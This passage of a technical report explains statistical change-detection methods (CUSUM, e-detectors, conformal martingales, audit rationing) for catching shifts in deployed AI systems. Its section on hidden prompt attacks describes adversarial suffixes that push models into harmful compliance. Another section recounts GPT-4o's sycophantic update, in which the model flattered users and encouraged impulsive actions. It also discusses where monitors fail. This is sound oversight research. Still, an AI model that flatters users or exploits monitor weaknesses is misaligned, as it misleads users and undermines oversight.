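The simplest e-detector is the Shiryaev-Roberts formula with a more general factor in place of the likelihood ratio. It works like a bet that starts with an empty pot. The operator adds one unit of money before each observation, and afterwards the whole pot is multiplied by the factor. The factor must average at most 1 under normal operation, given everything observed so far. For example, the likelihood ratio for a rise in the flag rate from 1% to 2% is 2 for a flag and 0.99 for a pass, which averages at most 1 if the chance of a flag is 1% or less. The normal rate can therefore vary from hour to hour and depend on earlier answers, as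 long as it never exceeds 1%.

If the change is unknown in advance, the operator can run several e-detectors, each tuned to a different change, and average them, because an average of e-detectors is also an e-detector. Replacing the average with the maximum, as in the generalised likelihood ratio, generally breaks the guarantee. In an equal mix of K detectors, the best-tuned one has to reach at most Kγ instead of γ, which adds about ln K / D to the delay. For rises from 1% to anywhere between 2% and 20%, with γ at one million, the bound that Shin and colleagues derive is 19.3/D to first order, compared with 13.8/D for a known change. Not knowing the change therefore adds at most about 40% to the delay.

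They applied the method to the point margins of the Cleveland Cavaliers, a basketball team, which are neither independent nor identically distributed. With γ set to 1,000 games, the alarm came during the 2014–15 season, after LeBron James had rejoined the team. The delay bounds are less general than the false-alarm guarantee because they assume that observations after the change are independent.

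### When the normal distribution is unknown too

A newly released system may have no record of normal operation. *Conformal test martingales*, developed by Vladimir Vovk and others, need neither f₀ nor f₁. They rank each new score among the scores so far, break ties at random and divide the rank by the number of scores. If the scores are exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely, the values pₙ are independent and uniform between 0 and 1, whatever distribution the scores come from.

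An algorithm then bets that the p-values are not uniform. It chooses a function f whose average over [0, 1] is 1, and multiplies its capital S by f(pₙ) at each step. If it raises an alarm when S reaches 1/α, the chance of a false alarm is at most α, however long the monitor runs. To control the mean time to false alarm instead, the operator sums the ratios Sₙ/Sᵢ over all past times i and sets the alarm to go off when the sum reaches γ.

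Vovk, Petej and colleagues (2021), in *Retrain or not retrain*, proposed using the capital to decide when to retrain a model. On a wine quality dataset, the capital began to climb steeply soon after the change and reached about 10⁷⁰. It grew fastest for the model whose accuracy fell most, which is useful for an audit trigger.

Knowing so little can make the delay very long. The bets lose money while nothing changes, and the algorithm has to win it back after the change. Bhattacharyya and Ramdas give an example in which the delay is at least about 9% of the time before the change, so a change after a million answers would go undetected for roughly another 90,000. When the operator controls the mean time to false alarm, the delay can grow with the square root of γ instead of its logarithm.

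They address this by starting a new bet, with fresh capital, at every observation and by learning the score from the data as well. They prove that the delay is then ln γ / D to first order, the same as if both distributions were known. In a simulation in which the mean of a normally distributed variable rose by 1.2 standard deviations, restarting alone cut the median delay by a factor of up to about 350. The theorem covers only changes that come late. After an early change, the few observations from before it soon make up a negligible share of the data, and no method can learn the original distribution from them.

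An ordinary conformal test also raises alarms for harmless input shifts. WATCH, a method by Prinster and colleagues, corrects for these shifts. It estimates how much more common each kind of input has become and weights past observations accordingly when it ranks a new one. If the model handles the new inputs well, the ranks stay uniform. A second test, on the inputs alone, determines when the correction starts and helps diagnose alarms. If only the main test raises an alarm, the relation between inputs and outcomes has probably changed. If both tests raise alarms, the likely cause is an input shift too extreme to correct for.

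Prinster and colleagues first tested WATCH on medical spending data, with a harmless input shift after 500 of 3,000 observations. Averaged over 200 runs, the ordinary conformal test crossed its alarm threshold and WATCH did not. They then introduced harmful changes in the relation between inputs and outcomes, and compared WATCH with an earlier method by Podkopaev and Ramdas that tracks the model's error rate directly. The table shows the average number of observations before an alarm.

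| Dataset | WATCH, 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm | Error rate, same limit | WATCH, γ = 20,000 | Error rate, same γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medical spending | 116 | 537 | 102 | 111 |
| Bike rentals | 190 | 603 | 156 | 154 |
| Superconductors | 173 | 803 | 143 | 193 |

WATCH detects changes three to five times as fast under the strict limit on false alarms. With a fixed γ, the advantage is much smaller, and it disappears on the bike rental data. An operator who can tolerate occasional false alarms therefore gains little speed from WATCH, though it still avoids alarms from harmless shifts. Its guarantee assumes that the weights are exactly right, and WATCH needs the true outcome for every observation, which the operator of a chatbot rarely has.

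All of these methods work best when someone chooses a good score in advance, which is hard for free text. Zhou, Ouyang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Detect Shifts in Unstructured Data Streams via Monitoring-by-Betting*, let the score change as the data arrive. At each step, an algorithm uses past observations to guess when and how the stream changed. It then trains a classifier f̂ to distinguish observations after that date from earlier ones. The return on the next observation is its score minus the average score of m observations Zᵢ that the operator collected beforehand:

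$$r_t=\hat f_t(X_t)-\frac1m\sum_{i=1}^m \hat f_t(Z_i),\qquad M_t=(1+M_{t-1})(1+\lambda r_t).$$

The procedure raises an alarm when M reaches γ. Because the average over the Zᵢ is only an estimate, the mean time to false alarm is guaranteed to be at least γ only in the limit of large m. In simulations with m between 10 and 1,000, it fell below the target mainly with the smallest m and the largest target, 10,000 observations. Zhou and colleagues chose m = 30. That may be too few for a γ of one million, because an error in the estimate can shift many bets in the same direction, and the effect builds up over a long run.

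The researchers compared classifiers based on embeddings (numerical summaries of a text) with classifiers based on yes-or-no questions proposed by a language model. In one test, the share of restaurant reviews that mentioned the ambiance rose from 52% to 88%. The question-based monitor soon included a question about ambiance and detected the change almost as fast as a monitor built with knowledge of the actual change. A fixed monitor that the researchers had aimed at ambiance in advance was slow because their written description of the shift captured it poorly.

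The most realistic test used an AI scribe, a tool that drafts clinical notes, at the University of California, San Francisco. The vendor had updated the model in February 2026 without disclosing the specifics. Zhou and colleagues monitored how rheumatologists edited the drafts in the 60 days before and after the update. All the adaptive monitors detected the change substantially faster than the fixed ones, and this time those that used embeddings did best. The question-based monitor was the most useful for finding the cause. In one run, it showed that the share of notes from which doctors removed unnecessary content had fallen from 91% to 68%. The update had improved the drafts, as many of the doctors confirmed, so the alarm was correct but the change wasn't harmful. Running the question-based monitor cost a median of $13.59 for a stream of at most 250 notes, or at least five cents a note.

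### Dependent answers, late labels and users who change the outcome

Answers in the same conversation are rarely independent. Suppose that after one flagged answer the user persists, and the grader flags the next answer with a probability of 30%. The factor in the e-detector for a rise from 1% to 2% then averages 1.29 instead of at most 1, so the pot grows although nothing has changed. E-detectors allow for dependence only if the ceiling holds after every history. As a simple solution, the operator can count each conversation, or each user's day, as a single observation and mark it as flagged if any answer in it was flagged. This leaves fewer observations, and each comes later. Dependence between users remains, for instance when many copy the same prompt from a website.

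Late labels add their lag to the detection delay and can also bias the monitor. For example, Feng and colleagues' hospital algorithm predicts which patients will return within 30 days of discharge. The hospital can label a patient who returns on day 3 that same day, but it must wait until day 30 to label a patient as not returning. If it fed labels into a new monitor as they arrived, every label in the first month would be a return, and the monitor would raise an alarm almost immediately. The hospital should instead count each patient 30 days after discharge, even if the patient returns sooner.

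The harder problem is that doctors act on the predictions. If follow-up appointments halve a correctly predicted risk of 30%, a CUSUM detector tuned to this difference, with γ at one million, would raise a needless alarm after about 230 such patients. If these patients' risk without appointments instead doubles to 60% and the appointments halve it to 30%, the outcomes still match the predictions, so D is zero and the monitor misses the change.

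Feng and colleagues conclude that the monitor needs a causal target, such as how many patients would have returned without the appointments. To estimate it, the hospital has to make assumptions about why some patients received appointments, or withhold the prediction for some patients chosen at random. If it withheld 5% of predictions, detecting the rise from 30% to 60% would take about 1,400 high-risk patients instead of about 70. Patients whose predictions were withheld might also miss an appointment that would have helped them.

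Edits to an AI scribe's drafts have the same weakness. Doctors make fewer edits when the drafts improve, but also when they start to trust the tool too much and stop checking. Monitoring edits can't distinguish these two causes, but having experts review a random sample of signed notes could.

### Watching many behaviours at once

An operator will want to monitor more than one kind of harm. Suppose k independent monitors run side by side, each with a mean time to false alarm of γ observations. The waiting times are roughly exponential, so the first false alarm from any of them comes after about γ/k observations on average. With γ at one million, 100 monitors would produce a false alarm about every 10,000 answers, or once a day at the volume in the earlier examples.

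To restore the overall rate, the operator gives each monitor a mean time to false alarm of kγ. The threshold rises from ln γ to ln γ + ln k, and the delay becomes

$$\frac{\ln\gamma+\ln k}{D},$$

where D is the information rate for the behaviour that actually changes. For 100 monitors, ln k is 4.6. The delay in the 1%-to-2% example rises from about 3,500 answers to 4,700, which is a small price for covering a hundred times as many behaviours.

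The calculation with γ/k assumes independent monitors, but Shin and colleagues' result on averages makes that assumption unnecessary. If each of the k monitors is an e-detector, the operator can average them and raise an alarm when the average reaches γ, and the guarantee holds however strongly the monitors are correlated. One monitor reaching kγ is enough to trigger the alarm, so the extra delay is again at most about ln k / D.

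The average can also give more weight to graver harms. The added delay for a monitor with weight w is then ln(1/w) / D instead of ln k / D. In the example, if one grave behaviour gets half the weight and 99 others share the rest equally, the added delay is about 180 answers for the grave behaviour and about 1,350 for each of the others, compared with 1,180 for each under equal weights.

All this assumes that the operator grades every answer for every behaviour. If the budget allows only one of the 100 graders to examine each answer, each behaviour gets a hundredth of the observations, and the delay rises from 4,700 answers to 470,000.

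## How well has CUSUM done on real models?

Most of the delays so far come from formulas. Measuring a delay on a real model requires knowing when the change happened, which is often unclear for a deployed system. *CUSUM-Shaped Inference-Time Monitoring and Targeted Re-Decoding for Quantized Small Language Model Reasoning* (2026), for example, describes a CUSUM-like rule for deciding when a small model should redo part of its reasoning, but the rule's delay can't be measured without labelled change points. Researchers therefore use recorded data in which someone has marked the change, or they make the change themselves. None of the five main tests below ran CUSUM on a deployed system.

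### Made-up passages within one answer

*Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (Itkin, 2026) treats a single answer from a language model as a stream of tokens, or word fragments. The change point is the first token of a passage that a human annotator marked as a hallucination, or something the model made up. The test set contained 2,700 recorded answers, 943 of which had at least one such passage. For each token, the detectors received 33 measurements, such as the probability the model had given it.

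Itkin set the thresholds so that the mean time to false alarm, γ, was 100 tokens. With an estimated information rate D of 3.5 per token, Lorden's bound puts the smallest possible delay at ln 100 / 3.5, or 1.3 tokens. A CUSUM that modelled the measurements as independent normal variables had a delay of about 41 tokens. Itkin then trained a neural network that reads the tokens in order and ran CUSUM on its output. This learned CUSUM had a delay of 11.5 tokens.

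| Detector | Delay when it caught the onset | Onsets caught |
|---|---|---|
| Linear classifier, one token at a time | 30.8 tokens | 31% |
| Nonlinear classifier, one token at a time | 17.9 tokens | 40% |
| Learned CUSUM | 11.5 tokens | 24% |

The average delays leave out the onsets that the detector missed, so they make detection look faster than it is. Counting a miss as a delay lasting until the end of the answer raises the average to between 56 and 66 tokens. The limit on false alarms is also very loose. Answers average about 120 tokens, so with γ at 100 a detector raises about 1.2 false alarms per answer that has nothing made up. An alarm before the onset counted as a miss, which probably explains why the learned CUSUM caught more onsets (32%) when Itkin raised γ to 200.

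To explain the gap between 11.5 and 1.3 tokens, Itkin calculates how much of the available evidence a score actually uses. Let Y be the amount that a score adds to the CUSUM total at each token, negative on average before the change and positive after it. Find the number ω > 0 for which the average of e^{ωY} before the change is exactly 1. The delay is then about

$$\frac{\ln\gamma}{I},\qquad I=\omega\,\mathbb{E}_1[Y],$$

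where 𝔼₁ is the average after the change. I reaches D only if the score is equivalent to the likelihood ratio. For the learned score ω is 0.95 and the average of Y is 0.82, so I is 0.78, less than a quarter of D. That alone lengthens the delay from 1.3 to 5.9 tokens.

Itkin attributes the remaining factor of two to correlation. The network's scores for neighbouring tokens are so similar that they don't count as independent evidence. The long-run theory of correlated scores, which predicts 126 tokens, doesn't apply because the alarm comes too soon.

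Rescaling the score can't help, because it leaves I unchanged. Itkin also added a measurement that carried new evidence, but the delay stayed the same. The bottleneck seems to be the step that compresses 33 measurements into one number. Much of the difference between made-up and faithful text is in the spread of the measurements rather than their averages, and a CUSUM that tracks a shift in the average mostly misses that difference. The floor of 1.3 tokens is therefore a poor guide to what this kind of detector could achieve.

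Of the 19 tokens the learned CUSUM saved over the linear classifier, about 13 came from a better score for each token and only 4.5 from CUSUM's method of adding up the scores. With a more realistic γ of one million tokens, or about one false alarm per 8,000 answers, the formula gives the learned score a delay of 18 tokens. Made-up passages last 11 tokens on average, so most would end before the alarm.

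### Falling accuracy in long conversations

Şenol (2026), in *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning*, tested CUSUM on conversations of 100 turns. At each turn the model received an update on, for example, the stock in several warehouses, then answered a question whose exact answer a program had computed. When the model saw the whole conversation so far, its accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, even if the questions never became harder. The conversations with questions of constant difficulty were supposed to define normal behaviour. Because accuracy fell in them too, Şenol could in most cases find no threshold for CUSUM on accuracy that kept false alarms to at most 5% of these conversations.

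In a second version, the model saw only the new message and a correct summary of the current state. Its accuracy now stayed level until Şenol made the questions harder or easier on a schedule. Şenol developed the detection rules on GPT-4o-mini, then applied them unchanged to Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B. Each model went through 18 conversations with changes in difficulty and 12 without. A detection counted only if it came within 33 turns of a change.

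CUSUM, applied to the average accuracy over the last 20 turns, detected the change in 6 of the 18 conversations whose difficulty changed on Llama and 1 of 18 on Gemma. A rival rule used a coherence score, which measures whether consecutive steps of the model's reasoning contradict each other. On Llama, it raised alarms in 11 of the 18 changing conversations, but also in 6 of the 12 whose difficulty never changed. On Gemma, it raised alarms in 16 of the 18 and 3 of the 12. Because half the unchanging conversations on Llama produced a false alarm, the 11 detections there are weak evidence that the rule can detect a change.

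CUSUM failed partly because of a design fault. The rule needed 20 turns to fill its first average and then skipped the next 20 values, so it could not raise an alarm before turn 40. In 12 of the 18 changing conversations, the first change came at turn 34. After seeing the results, Şenol tried a CUSUM that used each turn's result directly and took turns 1 to 30 as its baseline. It detected changes in 14 of the 18 conversations on Llama and 15 of the 18 on Gemma.

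The correction fixed the detection speed but not the false alarms. A threshold that produced no false alarms in 12 unchanging conversations on GPT-4o-mini produced 3 in 12 on Llama. Twelve conversations are also too few to confirm a 5% limit, since zero false alarms in 12 is compatible with a true rate of 22%. This CUSUM, like WATCH, also requires the correct answers. CUSUM applied to coherence, which doesn't require them, caught only 5 of 18 changes on Llama and 8 of 18 on Gemma, and its alarms usually came later.

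Other signals that don't require knowing the correct answers can be misleading. When GPT-4o-mini was given its full history, its accuracy fell from 61% to 8%, while the similarity between its repeated answers to the same question rose from 0.94 to 0.98. The model was consistently describing the same wrong picture of the warehouse.

One conversation also contains too little evidence. A drop in accuracy from 80% to 60% has an information rate, D, of about 0.10 per turn. Limiting the chance of a false alarm in 100 turns to 5% requires a γ of about 1,950, so the delay, ln γ / D, is 72 turns, more than remain after a change at turn 34. Monitoring six conversations together gives six answers per turn and cuts the delay to 12 turns. This is consistent with Şenol's simulations, in which one conversation gave an 80% chance of detection within 33 turns only if accuracy dropped by about 50 percentage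 points. Six conversations were enough for a drop of 20 points, and 18 for a drop of 10.

This weakness matters much less for scheduling audits than for rescuing a single conversation, because the operator can pool thousands of conversations.

### Image classifiers

CUSUM did much better on medical images. In *Quantifying input data drift in medical machine learning models*, Prathapan, Samala and colleagues (2024) monitored a model that looks for breast cancer in mammograms. The daily score was the model's specificity, the share of 100 cancer-free patients it correctly cleared. The images came from real patients, but the researchers simulated the shift by applying a noise-removing filter after 60 days. Average specificity rose from 83.7% to 87.6%, an increase of about 1.6 times its day-to-day standard deviation.

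They repeated the experiment 1,000 times with different samples of patients and compared the delays with theory. The charts' settings are in standard deviations.

| Shift the chart is tuned to | Threshold | Measured delay | Theoretical delay | Mean time to false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 | 3.1 days | 4.3 days | 285 days |
| 1 | 5 | 4.1 days | 5.3 days | 990 days |
| 2 | 4 | 7.1 days | 8.2 days | 14,979 days |
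| 2 | 5 | 8.9 days | 10.2 days | no false alarms |

Theory and measurement agree to within about a day. The longest times to false alarm are extrapolations, because each run had only 60 normal days. The filter also made the model look better. The data included only cancer-free patients, so it would have taken an audit to find out whether the model had started to miss more cancers.

Another of their simulations, with artificial scores, shows how much bad tuning can delay an alarm. The average score fell by 0.6 standard deviations, but the chart was tuned to a fall of 2. With a threshold of 5 and a mean time to false alarm of about 62,500 days, the chart took 424 days to raise an alarm. For a chart tuned to the actual shift, with the same mean time to false alarm, Lorden's formula gives about 61 days.

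*Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts* (Franck, Driscoll and colleagues, 2025) uses CUSUM to monitor whether a classifier's stated probabilities are right. When a calibrated classifier gives pictures a 70% chance of showing a vehicle, 70% of them do. For each picture, the CUSUM compares the hypothesis that the stated probability is correct with the hypothesis that it is wrong in a direction chosen beforehand, such as being too confident.

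One test used a neural network trained to distinguish vehicles from animals, with all planes and birds removed from the training pictures. The chart was run once, on 8,000 pictures of other things followed by 2,000 of planes and birds, with the chance of a false alarm set at 1 in 100,000 per picture. It raised no alarm during the first 8,000 pictures and raised one after 47 pictures of planes and birds. In simulations with a much looser target of one false alarm per 200 steps, the average time to a false alarm was between 205 and 234 steps, and the average detection delay was between 14 and 43 steps.

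The success depended on some favourable conditions. Every picture after the change was of a new kind, and Franck and colleagues expect a longer delay if new kinds appear only occasionally. They tried four charts, each tuned to a different error, and two missed the change. The charts also need the correct label for each picture. The researchers had to correct the network's probabilities first, because the raw ones were overconfident from the start and made the total climb rapidly even without a change.

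### Attacks hidden in prompts

Alshaalan and Rodrigues (2026), in *Detecting Fluent Optimization-Based Adversarial Prompts via Sequential Entropy Changes*, used CUSUM within a single prompt to detect algorithm-written suffixes that make a model comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse. The detector tracks entropy, a measure of uncertainty in the model's next-token predictions, as the model processes the prompt. It takes its baseline from the system prompt, the operator's fixed instructions at the start of every conversation. If the user's message keeps producing higher entropy than the system prompt did, the running total climbs and the detector raises an alarm.

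The evaluation covered six open models, each with 1,012 attacks and 1,012 harmless prompts that were about as predictable as the most fluent attacks. It used the threshold that gave the best F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines the share of attacks caught with the share of alarms that were correct. CUSUM scored 0.77 to 0.85 across the models, compared with 0.74 to 0.83 for the best version of an older method that looks for improbable stretches of text. The paper doesn't report a delay in tokens, but on LLaMA-2-7B every alarm on an attack prompt fell inside the suffix.

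On that model, about one harmless prompt in five set off an alarm. No operator could start an audit after every alarm. The detector is more useful for deciding which prompts deserve a second check that takes less work than an audit. In a stream of 17,297 prompts, 4% of them attacks, Alshaalan and Rodrigues sent only the suspicious ones to LLaMA Guard, a separate safety model. This cut calls to LLaMA Guard by up to 42% with no loss in F1.

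When the researchers tuned the threshold on some types of attack and tested it on another, F1 fell below 0.5. Much of that drop occurred because a test on one type of attack has far fewer attacks for the same number of harmless prompts, so false alarms lower F1 more. But CUSUM also no longer outperformed the older method. The researchers don't claim that CUSUM is optimal here, since entropy is not a log-likelihood ratio and successive tokens are far from independent.

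### Real changes in service

Developers' accounts show how they discover faults without such a detector. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT, and made it sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the rollout began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. The company monitored user feedback and internal signals for the next two days, and by Sunday the problem was clear. It changed the system prompt that night and began to restore the previous version on Monday. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT’s sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes widespread user reports before the rollback.

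The first warning came before the release, when some expert testers said the model felt slightly off. OpenAI went ahead because its automatic evaluations looked good and users in a small trial liked the new version.

A CUSUM on user ratings would probably have missed this change, because the ratings favoured the new model. OpenAI had no evaluation of sycophancy in its release process, and faster detection could not have made up for that. If it had used a grader that flagged 5% of the old model's answers as sycophantic and 10% of the new one's, CUSUM with γ at one million would have needed about 670 graded answers, or under two hours at 10,000 a day. But a developer with such a grader could run it on both versions before the release.

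Anthropic's faults of August and September 2025 are a better case for continuous monitoring, because no announced release marked their start. Anthropic's *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (2025) traces them to three bugs in the infrastructure that runs its Claude models. The first began on 5 August and sent 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests to the wrong servers. According to a company notice quoted in Willison's *Anthropic status* (2025), the effect grew from 29 August and ended on 4 September. In the worst hour, on 31 August, 16% of Sonnet 4 requests went to the wrong servers. The other two bugs appeared in late August and produced different symptoms, such as odd characters in the output.

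Users noticed the problems before Anthropic did. Some complained in early August, but Anthropic found their reports hard to distinguish from the usual variation in feedback. It began to investigate in late August, about three weeks after the first bug appeared, when complaints had become more frequent and persistent. The Decoder's *Anthropic explains recent Claude quality drop* reports the company's admission that the problems went unnoticed internally for too long. The routing was "sticky", so once the system had sent a user to a wrong server, it tended to send them there again. About 30% of the users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had at least one message misrouted, while others had no trouble.

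At first, the bug would have moved a monitored score only slightly. If a grader flags 1% of normal answers and 10% of misrouted ones, misrouting 0.8% of requests raises the overall share flagged from 1% to 1.07%. Even a CUSUM tuned to exactly that rise would need about 540,000 graded answers to detect it, or 54 days at 10,000 a day. With 16% misrouted, the share flagged is 2.4% and the delay is about 1,850 answers, or less than five hours. A single overall score would therefore probably have caught the bug only after it grew worse on 29 August, which is about when Anthropic began to investigate. Counting flags separately for each type of server would have cut the initial delay to about 12,000 graded answers, or little more than a day.

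In a similar case, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* (2026) traced a month of complaints to three changes in its products. The Decoder's *Anthropic confirms Claude Code problems and promises stricter quality controls* dates the first to 4 March, when Anthropic reduced the default amount of reasoning, and the company had resolved all three by 20 April. According to InfoQ (2026), Anthropic's internal evaluations and its staff's own use of the product had caught none of them. The monitor has to measure the product that people use, because the API was unaffected and fixed test prompts sent through it would have recorded no change, however often anyone ran them.

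### Baseline, persistence and transfer

CUSUM succeeded where the score was stable before the change. Specificity on mammograms stayed near a constant average for 60 days, and Franck and colleagues corrected the classifier's probabilities before applying CUSUM. Şenol's full-history conversations had no normal period to use as a baseline. Xie similarly cautions that a fixed baseline may not be adequate for AI agents that learn or drift in service.

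The shift also has to last long enough for evidence to accumulate. An attack suffix runs to the end of the prompt, and accumulating evidence across it raised F1 on LLaMA-2-7B from 0.70 to 0.82. A made-up passage of 11 tokens provides much less evidence. The faults at OpenAI and Anthropic lasted for days or weeks, long enough for CUSUM to detect them using any grader with a reasonable information rate.

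A signal that works on one model may not work on another. Şenol's thresholds from GPT-4o-mini produced too many false alarms on Llama, whereas Alshaalan and Rodrigues computed a new baseline and threshold for each model. An operator who replaces a model should expect to do the same. A short baseline is also risky. *Label-Free Performance Monitoring of Wireless Foundation Models* (Darabi, Jalali and colleagues, 2026) ran CUSUM on simulated radio channels and set thresholds from 100 windows of normal data. The detector met its false-alarm target in 113 of 135 cases. This rose to 128 when the thresholds allowed for more frequent extreme values, and to all 135 when the amount of normal data was also doubled.

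Suppose a chatbot's operator estimates the normal share of flagged answers from one day's 10,000 answers and gets 1%. The true share could easily be 1.1%. If so, a CUSUM tuned to detect a rise from 1% to 2%, with γ set to one million answers, would raise false alarms four or five times as often as planned.

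## How can costly audits be rationed without losing much speed?

Several detectors that did well on real models needed expensive information, such as the correct label for every picture. For a chatbot, the operator would usually have to pay an expert to review answers, and few operators could afford that for 10,000 answers a day. Reviewing a random 1% would cut the cost by 99%, but detection would take about a hundred times as long. Some rules skip most observations but delay detection far less, because they use earlier results to decide when to look again.

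### The constrained problem

The *audit fraction*, α, is the share of time steps on which the operator audits before any change. If τ is the time of the alarm, the problem is to

$$\text{minimise the worst-case delay, subject to}\quad \mathbb{E}_\infty[\tau]\ge\gamma \quad\text{and}\quad \text{audit fraction}\le\alpha.$$

*Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection in Minimax Settings* (Banerjee and Veeravalli, 2012) proposed this formulation for costly observations of any kind. The second constraint covers only the time before the change, because the delay already accounts for observations after it. The constraint applies to a long-run average, since a sensible rule without prior knowledge of the change starts by observing and would therefore observe at all of the first few steps. The theory takes α as given, although in practice the best value depends on the price of an audit.

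### Pauses that depend on the evidence

The idea behind these rules is easiest to see when the operator knows the probability ρ that the change comes at the next step. Shiryaev's procedure then tracks the probability p that the change has already come. Banerjee and Veeravalli (2011), in *Data-Efficient Quickest Change Detection with On-Off Observation Control*, added a lower threshold B to it. The operator takes observations only while p is at least B. Below B the operator skips them, and p rises through the passage of time alone:

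$$p_{n+1}=p_n+(1-p_n)\rho.$$

The further a reassuring result pushes p below B, the longer the pause lasts. This procedure is called DE-Shiryaev (DE for "data-efficient").

According to Veeravalli and Banerjee, a procedure that skips more than half of the observations before a change can still detect it with a delay within 10% of the full procedure's, for normally distributed data and moderate false-alarm probabilities. In one case simulated in 2011, the mean rose by one standard deviation and the false-alarm probability was 1 in 10,000. Skipping a quarter of the observations before the change hardly affected the delay, and skipping 70% lengthened it by about 10%.

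Much heavier rationing causes long delays. In another simulation, the change came after 100 steps on average, and the operator could take at most a tenth of the usual observations. Meeting that limit required setting B at about 94%, so the operator took no observations until the change had very probably happened. The average detection delay was 250 steps.

The operator of an AI system rarely knows ρ. DE-CuSum, the procedure from the 2012 paper, replaces it with a fixed number μ that the operator chooses. It adds up log-likelihood ratios as CUSUM does, but lets the total fall below zero, to −h at the lowest. While the total is negative, the operator skips observations and adds μ at each step until the total is back at zero:

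$$W_{n+1}=\begin{cases}\max\bigl(W_n+\ln L(X_{n+1}),\,-h\bigr) & \text{if } W_n\ge 0,\\[2pt] \min\bigl(W_n+\mu,\,0\bigr) & \text{if } W_n<0.\end{cases}$$

The length of the pause therefore depends on the *undershoot*, the amount by which the total drops below zero. With μ at 0.1, an undershoot of 0.35 leads to a pause of four steps. No pause lasts longer than about h/μ steps.

In normal operation W falls by an average of D₀ per observation, where D₀ is the Kullback-Leibler divergence of the normal from the changed distribution. It rises by μ per skipped step. Over a long period the falls and rises must balance, so without a limit on the undershoot

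$$\alpha\approx\frac{\mu}{\mu+D_0}.$$

Banerjee and Veeravalli checked this formula on a normal variable whose mean rises by 0.75 standard deviations. With μ at 0.1, the formula gives an audit fraction of 26%, and the simulated fraction was 25% at the highest alarm threshold they tried.

Skipping observations doesn't cause extra false alarms. DE-CuSum's total never exceeds that of an ordinary CUSUM on the same data, so a threshold of ln γ still guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least γ. With an audit fraction of 25%, the pauses make false alarms about four times as rare, so the operator can lower the threshold by ln 4, or about 1.4, and detect changes sooner.

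In the same simulations, observing half the time added little to the delay, and observing a quarter of the time added about 6 steps. With γ at 1,000, ordinary CUSUM has a delay of about 25 steps to first order. If the operator instead chose a quarter of the observations at random, the delay would be roughly 80 steps, even after lowering the threshold in the same way.

The coin toss is slow because it keeps skipping three observations in four after the change, which cuts the information rate to a quarter and multiplies the whole delay. DE-CuSum skips observations only while its total is below zero. After a change the total soon climbs away from zero and the operator then takes every observation, so the added delay is a constant, however large γ is.

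The constant can still be large if α is small. Under Lorden's measure, it is finite only if h is finite, because otherwise a single extremely reassuring result just before the change could lead to a pause of any length.

### A monitor between audits

DE-CuSum gives the operator no information during a pause. *Quickest Change Detection with Cost-Constrained Experiment Design* (Lubenia and Banerjee, 2025) presents two-experiment CUSUM, which fills the pauses with a cheaper, less informative experiment. In this report, the cheap experiment is a monitor and the costly one is an audit.

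1. The operator starts with audits and adds each result's log-likelihood ratio to a total W, which begins at zero. If W passes the alarm threshold A, the alarm goes off.
2. If W falls below zero, the operator switches to the monitor. The undershoot, multiplied by a scale factor a, becomes a floor.
3. The monitor's log-likelihood ratios now move W up and down, but never below the floor.
4. When W rises above zero, or after N monitor readings, the operator resets W to zero and goes back to auditing.

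An earlier algorithm for two experiments began with the cheap one. Lubenia and Banerjee begin with the costly one to catch an early change, and this choice doesn't affect the long-run audit fraction.

In the main example, audit results and monitor readings are both normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1 and a mean of zero before the change. Afterwards the mean is 1 for an audit and 0.75 for the monitor. An audit result y therefore adds y − 0.5 to the total, and a monitor reading x adds 0.75x − 0.28. The scale factor is 1, the cap N is 2 and γ is 1,000, so the alarm threshold is 6.9. In the made-up path below, the change comes after step 4.

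| Step | Experiment | Reading | Added | W |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | audit | 0.9 | +0.40 | 0.40 |
| 2 | audit | −0.5 | −1.00 | −0.60, which becomes the floor |
| 3 | monitor | −0.4 | −0.58 | −0.60 |
| 4 | monitor | 0.2 | −0.13 | −0.60, then 0 because of the cap |
| 5 | audit | 0.2 | −0.30 | −0.30, the new floor |
| 6 | monitor | 1.2 | +0.62 | 0.32, then reset to 0 |
| 7 | audit | 2.1 | +1.60 | 1.60 |
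| 8 | audit | 0.9 | +0.40 | 2.00 |
| 9 | audit | 1.8 | +1.30 | 3.30 |
| 10 | audit | 2.4 | +1.90 | 5.20 |
| 11 | audit | 1.1 | +0.60 | 5.80 |
| 12 | audit | 1.9 | +1.40 | 7.20, alarm |

The cap ended the monitoring at step 4, and the monitor ended it at step 6. By chance, the readings after the change allowed faster detection than average, since auditing at every step would take about 14 steps, to first order, to detect the change.

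The reset at step 6 discarded the monitor's evidence. Only audit results count towards the alarm, and the monitor's output affects only when the next audit happens. An operator can therefore use a crude monitor without risking more false alarms.

### Why the delay stays within a constant

Lubenia and Banerjee prove that a threshold of ln γ guarantees a mean time to false alarm of at least γ for any scale factor and cap. The operator can choose those two numbers to give any audit fraction. The worst-case delay is then longer than with auditing at every step by a constant that does not depend on γ.

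Deleting the monitor phases from the record leaves an ordinary CUSUM on audit results, which takes at least γ steps on average to raise a false alarm. The monitor phases only add time, so the full procedure also takes at least γ steps on average.

The delay is longest when an audit just before the change looks so reassuring that the monitor cannot bring W back to zero, and the operator has to wait for all N readings. After that, W starts from zero and the audits push it upwards. It may fall below zero again, which adds at most N readings each time, but this happens only a few times on average, even for a very high threshold. The worst-case delay is therefore N plus the average delay when W starts from zero.

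To first order, no rule can do better. Evidence would accumulate more slowly under a rule that used the monitor for a fixed share of steps until the alarm than under one that used only audits at the end.

In simulations with half the steps audited, two-experiment CUSUM detected the change faster than choosing between the two experiments by coin toss. Its advantage is small when γ is 1,000 and larger when γ is one million. The coin toss gathers evidence at the average of the two information rates, 0.39 per step, so its first-order delay is about 18 steps at the lower γ and 35 at the higher. Auditing at every step takes 14 and 28 steps, and the two-experiment rule adds at most about 4 steps to each of these delays.

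### If the monitor is blind to the change

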